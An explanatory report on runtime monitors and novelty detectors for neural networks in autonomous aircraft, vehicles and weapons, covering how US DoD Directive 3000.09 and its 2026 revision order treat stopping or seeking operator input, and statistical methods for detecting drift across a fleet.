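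Torfah and colleagues labeled a moment in their simulated runs as safe if, roughly, the aircraft stayed within 2.5 meters of the centerline for at least 8 of the 10 time steps starting 5 steps later. The 5-step delay is meant to give the fallback time to act. They then trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about conditions such as the time of day and cloud cover, to predict the label.

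Such a monitor can raise an alert in familiar conditions where the network performs badly, which a novelty detector would miss. People can also read and check a decision tree. In TaxiNet's case, the alerts pointed to the aircraft's shadow, and an earlier project had shown that retraining on suitable images removed that problem.

The weakness is that engineers have to choose which conditions to vary. In the 2020 analysis, Berkeley and Boeing researchers added a tire mark to the simulated runway, found that it had almost no effect and removed it from their tests. Yet a long stretch of skid marks later caused the failures that Torfah and colleagues' first monitor missed. A long stretch of marks is a different condition from a single mark, but a team could plausibly have dismissed both after the first experiment.

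Torfah and colleagues also weighted the training so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous situations, accepting more false alarms as a result. They don't report how often either error occurred. The safe controller in their tests was a simple stand-in for a human pilot, so the simulations show that switching at the right moment helps, but they don't show that a real pilot could take over as smoothly.

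### Tests on smaller and military vehicles

Vanderbilt also tested a monitor on a one-tenth-scale car steered by a neural network. The monitor overestimates the set of positions the car could reach in the next moments, given the network's latest command. If any of those positions overlaps an obstacle, a conventional controller takes over and steers toward a gap at 0.7 meters per second instead of 1. The car hit obstacles only when it ran without the monitor.

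Karsai and colleagues measured the extra computing time over 20 runs with each of two learned controllers. It averaged 7 to 20 milliseconds on a Jetson TX2, an older module for small robots. The model car travels at most 2 centimeters in that time, and a vehicle moving at 20 meters per second would travel up to 40 centimeters. The delay is acceptable, but the method needs the positions of the obstacles and an accurate model of how the vehicle moves.

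The clearest test on military hardware used the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* describes the underlying toolkit as a way to verify mathematically that a vehicle's guidance algorithms are safe. On the MRZR, a learned component classified laser measurements as ground or non-ground so the vehicle could steer around obstacles. DARPA says the component satisfied proven mathematical properties and performed significantly better than a baseline system, but gives no figures.

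HRL's tools also include a monitor that measures how far the vehicle's behavior departs from its mathematical model. The monitor could detect some unfamiliar conditions, such as loose sand that changes how the vehicle responds to steering, but not an unfamiliar type of vehicle parked beside the path.

None of these problems involved identifying a target. The fallbacks were to stop, slow down or take another route, and the vehicles could measure whether the fallback had worked. The vehicle tests relied mostly on position, predicted paths or departures from a model, while the published error rates for novelty detection come from simulators and stored images.

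### Tools, successors and adoption

Much of the software is public. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal collects the program's work, Berkeley released its VerifAI toolkit as open source, and Vanderbilt published its tools for verifying neural networks and predicting reachable positions. Researchers also kept using the test problems. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the taxiing aircraft example but places it on a wet runway at dusk in low visibility, where obscured centerline markings are one possible cause of an accident.

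A later DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), combines neural networks with explicit rules and logical reasoning. Collins's ANSR project continues the earlier work on runtime monitoring and on a safety case that changes with the evidence. Its intended uses include autonomous intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, which is closer to target recognition than taxiing is.

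No public source documents an acquisition program that has adopted the monitors, though some use may be classified. After the first phase, DARPA's program manager, Sandeep Neema, said that important work remained "before these technologies become eligible for real-world deployment." According to Vardhan, the Pentagon's operational test office mentioned the program in 2022 and DARPA's deputy director mentioned it in 2024, but these mentions are not evidence that a fielded platform uses the program's software.

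Certification is one likely obstacle. According to the portal, military aircraft acquisition refers to civil certification processes, which expect developers to specify and verify a component's behavior completely before use. In 2023, Cofer judged that simple networks with a few numerical inputs could meet the emerging aviation standards, but that complex ones, such as those that process images, could not yet. TaxiNet is one of these complex networks, as is any network that recognizes vehicles in camera or radar images. Cofer listed SCOD and runtime assurance among the tools that might help complex networks meet the standards.

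## What autonomous weapons policy requires when a system cannot continue

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on weapons that select their own targets. Under it, a weapon that cannot finish an attack as its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive binds the military services, but it is department policy, not an act of Congress.

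The directive applies to two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track and home in on them by itself. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, such as a reconnaissance drone that labels a missile launcher as a truck, even if someone later acts on that label.

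### Limits set by the commander

Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a certain time and area, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints." These limits must be consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot stay within them, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

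The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), named only time. A munition that drifted over a neighboring town within its allotted 30 minutes would not have triggered the 2012 rule. The two versions also differ in other ways that matter here:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
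| If the weapon cannot meet them | Terminate or "seek" operator input | Terminate or "obtain" operator input |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that weapons behave this way | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform needs senior approval if it could then pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Meaning of minimizing failure | Not defined | Does not mean never engaging |

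The 2023 change from "seek" to "obtain" is small but useful. A developer could have argued that a weapon met the 2012 wording by sending a request and continuing when nobody replied, whereas the new wording requires a reply. "Sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure" but more realistic, since nobody can test a weapon on everything it may encounter.

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It is set to attack tanks within a five-kilometer square, in daylight, for 30 minutes. In minute 12 it detects a type of launcher that was not in its training data and labels it "tank" with 94% confidence. The rule does not stop the attack, because the time, place and light are all within limits. In minute 31 it correctly identifies a familiar type of tank, but the rule now requires it to break off or ask the operator, because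 the 30 minutes have passed.

The trigger therefore depends on the commander's limits, not on whether the input is novel. A clock, a navigation receiver and a light sensor could enforce all the limits in this example, so the directive does not require a novelty detector.

### Whether novelty could count as a constraint

The best argument that the rule implies a novelty check rests on another clause, which directs commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design and testing. If engineers tested a munition only in desert, desert is arguably an environmental constraint even if the orders don't include it, and using the munition in snow would violate that constraint. The commander cannot watch every frame, and a list of forbidden conditions covers only those its author thought of. A novelty detector is one of the few instruments that might pick up a change that isn't on the list.

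The wording suggests that the general phrase after time and area does not cover novel inputs. Lawyers often read such a phrase as covering more things of the same kind as those listed before it. A commander can set limits on time and area beforehand and a weapon can measure them, so the phrase would cover similar limits, such as wind speed, altitude or sea state. Novelty depends on how an image compares with a training set that the commander has probably never seen. The drafters also mentioned changes in "data inputs" in a different clause, so they could have mentioned them here.

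There is also a practical objection to treating every flag as a broken constraint. In Rainey and colleagues' radar tests, the detector flagged 96% of the images taken from a steep angle, although the network labeled 81% of those images correctly. Under this rule, a munition would rarely be able to attack from that angle, even if its commander considered the angle acceptable.

The narrower reading is more convincing, but a commander can make novelty a constraint by writing it into the orders, for example by allowing attacks only if the novelty score is 3 or lower. The rule would then apply to a novelty flag just as it does to the end of the 30 minutes. A program office could also build such a limit into the weapon's requirements. Both steps are voluntary, so two munitions with the same classifier could both comply with the directive even if only one checks for unfamiliar inputs.

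### Principles, monitoring and the meaning of failure

The directive also incorporates the department's 2020 AI principles. One of these, "governable," calls for AI that can "detect and avoid unintended consequences," and for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behavior. A novelty detector could help with the first part, but so could a monitor that predicts where a missile will land. The second part depends on someone seeing the unintended behavior, and a classifier that mistakes a launcher for a tank appears to work normally until the weapon attacks.

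The principles are too general to test directly. The directive requires the Pentagon's research and engineering office and its chief AI officer to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements." Those requirements could include novelty detection without any change to the directive.

The policy comes closest to a requirement about unfamiliar inputs when it has senior officials verify, before fielding, that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. An onboard detector would be good evidence of such a regime, but the clause does not specify where the monitoring must happen or how quickly it must work. An office that compared each month's recordings with the training data could plausibly satisfy it, although its warning would come after the munition had attacked the launcher.

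The policy also requires developers to test whether they can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data, and to show before fielding that they can do so fast enough to correct unintended behavior. To reprogram a weapon for a new type of vehicle, someone must first notice the vehicle and keep images of it. This is a reason to record flagged inputs even on weapons that do not act on the flags.

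The definition of failure is broad enough to cover a mistake about an unfamiliar vehicle, since the causes it lists include decoys, spoofing, jamming and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield." But a sentence added in 2023 defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. Minimizing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets."

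That sentence affects which thresholds are reasonable. With the hypothetical detector from the first section and a threshold of 1, a munition would fail to engage half of its valid targets, which might be hard to reconcile with its mission. The directive gives no number for an "acceptable" level and leaves the research and engineering office to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

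### Which weapons skip the senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous ones.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or platforms with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment.
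- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as some forms of jamming.

Under the definitions, an operator who selects one column of tanks has chosen a "specific target group," so a weapon that attacks only that column is semi-autonomous. An order to attack any tank of a certain model is not specific enough. The loitering munition in the example searches for its own targets, so it needs the full review.

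A crewed ship's missile defense will usually be exempt from the senior review if an operator can intervene. It still has to follow the terminate-or-ask rule, which applies to every weapon under the directive. But the check on data inputs is part of the review, so exempt weapons skip it. They are still monitored for changes in design or operational environment that call for more testing, but the clause requiring this does not mention data inputs. This gap is awkward because air defenses have very little time to distinguish unfamiliar missiles from unfamiliar friendly aircraft.

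An approved weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Training the munition to attack launchers might be more likely to count as a substantial change than training it to reject them. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Officials would then not check that the weapon can end an engagement or get operator input, but the weapon would still have to meet that requirement because the waiver clause does not cover that part of the directive. According to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, the defense secretary must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration.

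### A loitering munition with a radio link

The terminate-or-ask rule is easiest to apply to a slow weapon that can communicate. The figures in this case and the next two are invented. Suppose the munition starts its dive at 30 meters per second from 1,500 meters away, 20 seconds before its 30 minutes run out. The dive takes 50 seconds, so it cannot finish in time.

Terminating the engagement means pulling out of the dive. The munition must give up the target but may continue its mission, because the rule applies to the engagement. A commander who extended the window could send the munition back to the same tank.

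To request operator input, the munition sends an image and the reason for the request. Assuming transmission takes 2 seconds, the operator takes 20 and the munition needs 300 meters to pull out, a munition diving at 30 meters per second must send the request at least 960 meters from the target (22 × 30 + 300). At 1,500 meters, it has 18 seconds to spare. But the rule calls for operator input *before* the weapon continues, and diving toward the target while waiting looks like continuing. It is better for the munition to pull out first and send the request while circling, so that it is already out of the dive if the link drops.

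The directive leaves open whether an operator may relax a limit the commander set. A unit should settle this before launch, or an operator with 20 seconds to answer may extend the time window without authority. If novelty is one of the constraints, the question put to the operator should also include the novelty flag, because "time expired" and "unfamiliar vehicle" call for different checks.

### A loitering munition without a link

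A munition that is out of contact cannot obtain an answer, so its only option under the 2023 wording is to terminate the engagement. The directive does not specify what the munition does afterward. It could fly to a recovery area, disarm itself and crash on empty ground, or circle until it runs out of fuel. Circling is the worst choice because nobody controls where the munition falls. If the recovery area is 10 kilometers away, the munition needs 5.6 minutes to reach it. With 12 minutes of fuel left, it can search for at most 6.4 more minutes before leaving for the recovery area, or less if it keeps a reserve for wind.

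Losing the communications link does not by itself trigger the rule. An approved autonomous munition may keep selecting and attacking targets within its limits with nobody watching, unless the commander has made a working link one of those limits. The 2012 rule on lost communications covered only semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not have stopped this munition either.

Dropping that rule probably changed little. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon that could pick its own targets after losing contact needed senior approval. Under the 2023 version, such a weapon would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior approval too.

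If the commander has made novelty a constraint, the munition must pass over any vehicle flagged as novel and look for another. Passing over one vehicle is a fairly minor loss, but false alarms accumulate. At the highest rate in Rainey and colleagues' low-elevation tests, a munition would pass over almost a third of the tanks it had trained on. A commander might accept that rate near a town but not when facing an armored attack.

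### A missile seconds from impact

Three seconds before impact, a missile flying at 250 meters per second is 750 meters from its target. An operator cannot examine an image and reply in that time, but the missile can still terminate the engagement by turning away or disabling its warhead, if it was designed to do so.

Turning away soon becomes ineffective. With a sideways acceleration *a* of 100 m/s², about 10 g, the missile can move its point of impact by about ½*at*² in *t* seconds:

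| Time left when the flag appears | Shift if the missile turns at once | Shift after a 0.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 450 m | 313 m |
| 2 s | 200 m | 113 m |
| 1 s | 50 m | 13 m |

With one second left and a realistic delay, the missile can shift its point of impact by 13 meters, which may not move the blast off the street. A larger shift could bring the missile down on people nobody has assessed as a target. Disabling the warhead prevents the explosion, but the missile still hits at high speed. Unless the designers have worked out which outcome is least harmful, there is no clearly better option than continuing when a flag comes in the last second.

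Most control over this kind of weapon comes before launch. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. A missile with no way to abort can comply with the terminate-or-ask rule only if its developers show with sufficient confidence that it will finish within its limits. A novelty check is most useful on the launching aircraft or when the seeker first detects the target. With 20 seconds left instead of one, the missile could still reach an area the commander had chosen for aborted shots.

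### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary until September 3, 90 days later, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the annual review as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the 2012 version also had to be renewed, cancelled or certified as current within five years.

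The memorandum does not list the clauses to change, but the update has to fit a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while ensuring that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions of these terms could affect the 2023 directive's rule that a weapon that cannot stay within its limits has to stop or ask. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which fits a runtime monitor well. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance even "outside intended operating conditions," so a drafter could use it to justify letting the weapon continue.

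NSPM-11 also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would probably cover a supplier that remotely changed a detector's threshold.

The administration argues for speed on the grounds that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors fielded autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can protect troops and make attacks more precise, so delay would lead to more deaths. The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents annual reviews as a way to keep pace with the technology. That argument is somewhat persuasive for novelty detection, because a rule written around a 2023 detector would already be out of date.

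A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident, hoping the host country would then expel US forces. An adversary might do this by showing the weapon something its classifier reliably gets wrong. A novelty detector could catch some of these attempts, but not an object altered to look familiar.

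Gallego asked for answers by June 26 to six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the current reviews are too slow or too lax.

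In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop." The directive's text does not support this, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, was less worried than Gallego. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons but wanted Congress to put the human role into law.

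Some of this disagreement is about how long approval takes. An onboard check runs after the system is approved, so a faster review could in principle keep both the terminate-or-ask rule and any novelty detector. But setting the detector's threshold requires calibration images and realistic trials, and a rushed program may have too few of either. A policy revision that shortened testing could therefore weaken the check even if it left the rule unchanged.

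No revised directive had appeared publicly by December 2, 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version apparently still applies. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to have a new command for drones and other unmanned systems in initial operation by October 1, 2027.

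### Proposals in Congress

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would codify the review process. It would also require ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for operators, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. A repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior, and near misses.

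These provisions do not require novelty detection, but the repository could supply examples of fielded weapons' errors, which detector research lacks. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a bill passed by the full House with a Senate bill that had passed only in committee, so the final text was still open in mid-October.

The House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The directive could then cover some of the unarmed software it now excludes, such as a program that builds target lists from drone images.

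Stricter wording will not help much if programs don't follow it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition.

### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in 2024, covers all military AI, not just weapons. It implements ethical principles from a 2022 policy. The reliability principle requires the Ministry of Defence to keep reviewing and testing a system's performance, particularly when it deploys the system in new contexts. This comes closer to addressing novel conditions than the US list of time, area and other constraints does, but it places a continuing duty on people and does not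 specify what a weapon must do during an attack. The 2022 policy also rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement," a phrase about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment."

In 2023, the governments' expert group at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits resemble the commander's limits in Directive 3000.09, and a weapon could stay within all of them and still attack a mislabeled launcher.

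The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a stricter rule that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A classifier's response to a type of vehicle missing from its training data is hard to predict, so developers under this rule would have to explain what their weapon does with unfamiliar inputs. They could cite a novelty detector in that explanation, but its misses would have to be predictable too.

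## Combining flags across a fleet to detect drift

One flag from one drone is weak evidence, but the number of flags from many platforms can show that their inputs have changed. Suppose a fleet has 200 platforms, each scoring 50 inputs a day with a detector whose false alarm rate is 1%. If all 10,000 inputs are familiar, the fleet should raise about 100 flags a day. If the inputs are also independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10.

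A day with 150 flags is five standard deviations above the mean, which would almost never happen by chance. The increase would not be noticeable on any single platform, because each one's average would rise only from two flags every four days to three.

### Correlated inputs

Inputs from one platform are rarely independent, since they share a camera, a route and a day's weather. If flags on the same platform have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the fleet's flag count grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of inputs per platform. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 24. A day with 150 flags is then only about two standard deviations above the mean, and a count at least that high should occur by chance about one day in 50.

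Correlation between platforms is a bigger problem. If one weather system covers the whole fleet, a correlation of just 0.001 between every pair of inputs raises the standard deviation to 33. A larger fleet would average out differences between individual platforms, but not the effect of shared weather.

Engineers can measure how much the daily count varied over a few months of normal operation instead of guessing these correlations, but they have to keep the data in their original order. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), drift alarms with thresholds set on shuffled data had false alarm rates of 68% to 99% when the same data arrived in their natural order. Setting the thresholds on data in natural order removed the false alarms, but the tests then detected almost none of the harmful changes. A fleet with strongly correlated inputs may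 also have to choose between frequent false alarms and missed changes.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart is the simplest way to monitor the fleet's daily flag count. Engineers plot the count each day and investigate if it passes a limit, usually three standard deviations above normal. If the normal count is 100 flags and the standard deviation is 24, the limit is 172. The chart catches sudden jumps but is slow to catch a modest, lasting rise, because engineers compare each day's count with the limit separately.

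The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day. Its update rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is today's count, μ is the normal count and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and five for h, which here are 12 and 120 flags:

| Day | Flags | Change in S (flags − 112) | S |
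|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −22 | 0 |
| 2 | 136 | +24 | 24 |
| 3 | 124 | +12 | 36 |
| 4 | 148 | +36 | 72 |
| 5 | 130 | +18 | 90 |
| 6 | 145 | +33 | 123 (alarm) |

The control chart would have stayed silent all week, since no day came near 172.

Engineers judge such tests by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) notes that CUSUM has the shortest delay, or nearly the shortest, for a given time to a false alarm. If the daily counts are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the control chart takes about 44 days to detect a lasting rise of 24 flags a day, while CUSUM takes about 10. CUSUM also raises false alarms slightly less often, about once every 930 days compared with once every 740.

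Weather that lasts a week makes successive days correlated too, so CUSUM would raise false alarms more often. *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a method that allows for dependent data. Each day the method starts a new confidence sequence, a range that narrows as data arrive and, with probability at least 1 − α, contains the true flag rate at every later time. It declares a change when no single rate lies in all the ranges. The average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α days, which is 1,000 days for an α of 0.1%.

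A fleet may operate for months before anything changes, and martingale tests react more slowly after a long normal period. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) tests a new version whose detection delay, on synthetic data, grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 rounds each time the normal period became 2.7 times as long. At that rate, a change after 1,000 rounds would take 10 to 17 rounds longer to detect than one after 10 rounds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

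### Tests on the full scores

A flag count discards most of the information in the scores. In the invented example from the first section, 50% of familiar images score 1, 25% score 2 and 20% score 3, and the detector flags only scores of 4 and 5. Suppose these shares become 30%, 30% and 35% after some months. The flag rate is still 5%, although the scores have drifted toward the threshold.

A two-sample test compares all the recent scores with a reference set. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here the gap is 20 percentage points, at a score of 1. With 1,000 independent scores in each sample, a gap of about 6 points is significant at the 5% level, so the test would easily detect this drift.

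With 10,000 scores in each sample, a gap of 2 points is enough to be statistically significant, and many changes of that size will be harmless. Correlation also makes the test overstate significance, as it does with flag counts.

Pooling does not always help much. For *Nazar*, a system that monitors models on mobile phones, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared this test on batches of confidence scores with a fixed threshold on individual scores. The batch test was slightly better with more than four images per batch and worse with fewer. They chose the threshold, partly because it was unclear how long a device should wait to fill a batch.

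Newer tests learn what kind of change to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports that monitors that kept updating their estimate of the change detected it faster than fixed monitors with the same false alarm rate. Calibration sets of 30 examples were enough to control false alarms, which would be useful where radar images are scarce.

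*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports errors more fully. Its system correctly detected a shift in 694 of 800 tests, with an average delay of about 40 to 46 steps depending on the settings. In the other 106 tests, it either raised the alarm too early or also raised one on a comparison stream with no shift. False alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%.

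### Testing for harm without labels

All of these tests look for change, whether or not it harms accuracy. Rainey and colleagues point out that commercial drift monitors usually examine the data but not the model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that alarms based on input changes alone can lead to unnecessary retraining.

D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed to detect only harmful shifts, works as follows:

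1. During training, the network's last layer learns a range of plausible outputs for each input instead of a single one.
2. Engineers take many small batches of familiar inputs. For each batch, they draw a number of alternative sets of predictions from this range and record the largest share of inputs on which any set disagrees with the model's normal answers.
3. In the field, the monitor computes the same figure for a batch of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the figure is higher than in 90% of the familiar batches.

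The table gives the share of harmful shifts that D3M and three other methods detected, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs:

| Method | Tissue images from other hospitals | Newly collected photographs of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89%, 93%, 99% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
| Detectron, which also uses disagreement | 97%, 100%, 96% | 37%, 54%, 83% |
| Two-sample test with learned features (MMD-D) | 42%, 62%, 69% | 24%, 10%, 5% |
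| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 16%, 40%, 89% | 5%, 3%, 4% |

On the photographs, the two methods that measure only a change in the data detected it little or no more often than their permitted false alarm rate of 10%, even with 50 inputs. The change was too subtle for them but still harmed the model. Detectron did about as well as D3M, but it needs the original training data and has to retrain a network during operation. D3M needs neither, so it could run on a platform.

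D3M raised few false alarms on several years of hospital records that drifted without making the model noticeably less accurate. But it was erratic on a small heart-disease dataset, where the detection rate for batches of 50 averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points. A 10% false alarm rate per batch is too high for a fleet, because if each of 200 platforms tested one batch a day, about 20 would raise a false alarm. Pooling inputs from many platforms into one batch, or using a much stricter limit, would reduce the number of false alarms.

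Another approach is to train a second model to estimate the first one's error on each input. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks the share of inputs whose estimated error is above a calibrated threshold. Its limit on false alarms holds only if the share of inputs wrongly flagged as high-error does not rise. A move to a new region could break that assumption, since the second model may flag unfamiliar-looking vehicles that the first still labels correctly.

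A few true labels remove the need for such assumptions. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a helper model to label most inputs and then correct for the helper's mistakes. Suppose the helper's labels imply that the deployed model has an 8% error rate on a large set of unlabeled images. On a small set that people have labeled, the helper's labels imply a 10% error rate, but the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (15% − 10%), or 13%.

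One test gradually added noise to small photographs, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The model's average error passed the allowed limit at step 600. A monitor that used both labeled and unlabeled images raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labeled images did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. If analysts labeled ten images a day for a fleet, the first monitor's delay of about 160 steps would last 16 days. That is slow for a war, but labeling more images each day would shorten the delay.

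### What to record

A fleet log needs more than a list of flags:

| Record for each input | Use |
|---|---|
| Novelty score, whether or not the input was flagged | Detects drift below the threshold |
| Model version and calibration set | Separates software changes from changes in the world |
| Threshold in use | Explains why one unit flags more than another |
| Sensor and its settings | Reveals a faulty or dirty sensor |
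| Place and time of the observation | Links flags to terrain, weather or an enemy unit |
| Response, and the true label if anyone learns it | Shows what flags cost and whether they marked errors |

If each record takes 200 bytes, a platform with 50 inputs a day produces 10 kilobytes, which even a slow radio link can carry. The images take far more space, so the platform may have to keep them until it returns.

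Software versions matter because an update can look like drift. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a software update to a parking service set off a drift alarm about 10 minutes later. The alarm was correct because the service's processor load had changed, but an analyst without the version history might have looked for an outside cause.

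Raw flag counts can mislead when platforms use different thresholds. Suppose two units each score 5,000 familiar inputs a day with the detector from the first section. The unit with a threshold of 3 should raise 250 flags and the unit with a threshold of 4 should raise 50. If half of the second unit's platforms switch to a threshold of 3, the total rises from 300 to 400 although nothing in the field has changed.

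Conformal p-values make scores comparable across platforms, provided that each platform uses calibration scores from its own model version and sensor. The fleet can then count inputs with p ≤ 0.01. On every platform, about 1% of familiar inputs should meet this cutoff, whatever threshold the local commander uses.

The scale's accuracy depends on the calibration set. If all 200 platforms share one set of 999 images, the random choice of those images gives the expected daily count a standard deviation of about 31 flags. This error stays the same from day to day, so engineers can largely remove it by measuring the normal count during early operations instead of assuming it is 100. They have to measure it again whenever the calibration set changes.

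### Finding the source

A fleet total can hide a serious local change. If ten platforms move to an area with many unfamiliar vehicles and each raises three flags a day instead of one every two days, the total rises by only 25 flags a day. Testing each region, sensor and model version separately would show the change more clearly, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. With 40 groups and a 1% daily false alarm rate for each, about one day in three would have at least one false alarm.

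Hao and colleagues automate this search. Phones send each detection result, along with the device, time, place and model version, to a central "drift log", and the system adds the weather. It then ranks possible causes by a risk ratio. In their small example, both images taken in snow were flagged, compared with one of three taken on clear days, so snow has a risk ratio of 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3. The ratio for images taken in New York is 1.3. Once the system attributes the flags in snow to the weather, New York no longer qualifies as a separate cause.

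The method cannot find a cause that the log does not record. If one manufacturer's lenses blur the image and the log omits the manufacturer, the method may attribute the blur to a place or a phone model instead. Hao and colleagues tested the method on photographs with artificial weather, not on military data.

*LE3D* (2022), a drift detector for small networked sensors, compares similar sensors in the same place. If several drift together, it treats the change as natural. If only one drifts, the cause may be a fault or an attack. This is a sensible first check for a fleet, but jamming could affect every platform in an area at once and be mistaken for a natural change.

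### Changes that flag counts miss

Even a test on the full scores can miss slow drift if the reference keeps moving. Suppose the daily count of flags rises from 100 to 150 over a year, an increase of about four each month. Comparing each month with the previous one will never show a large difference. Engineers should therefore also keep a fixed reference from when they last tested the model.

The correct label for an input can change without affecting the scores, for example when an enemy captures vehicles of a friendly type. Only true labels can then reveal the change. If the enemy holds 5% of such vehicles, analysts have to establish who holds 59 randomly chosen ones to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was captured.

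A new mission can raise the flag count without harming accuracy. A unit that moves from desert to forest may set off a fleet alarm on its first day. Mission planners know about such moves in advance, so they can collect new calibration images or at least warn the people who monitor the count.

### Missing reports

The platforms that meet the most unfamiliar inputs may be the least able to report them. Suppose 40 of the 200 platforms enter a contested area where new enemy vehicles raise their flag rate to 10%. They raise 200 flags a day and the other 160 raise 80, for a total of 280, which is a clear alarm. If jamming then cuts off the 40, the total falls to 80, or 1% of the 8,000 inputs received, and the fleet looks normal.

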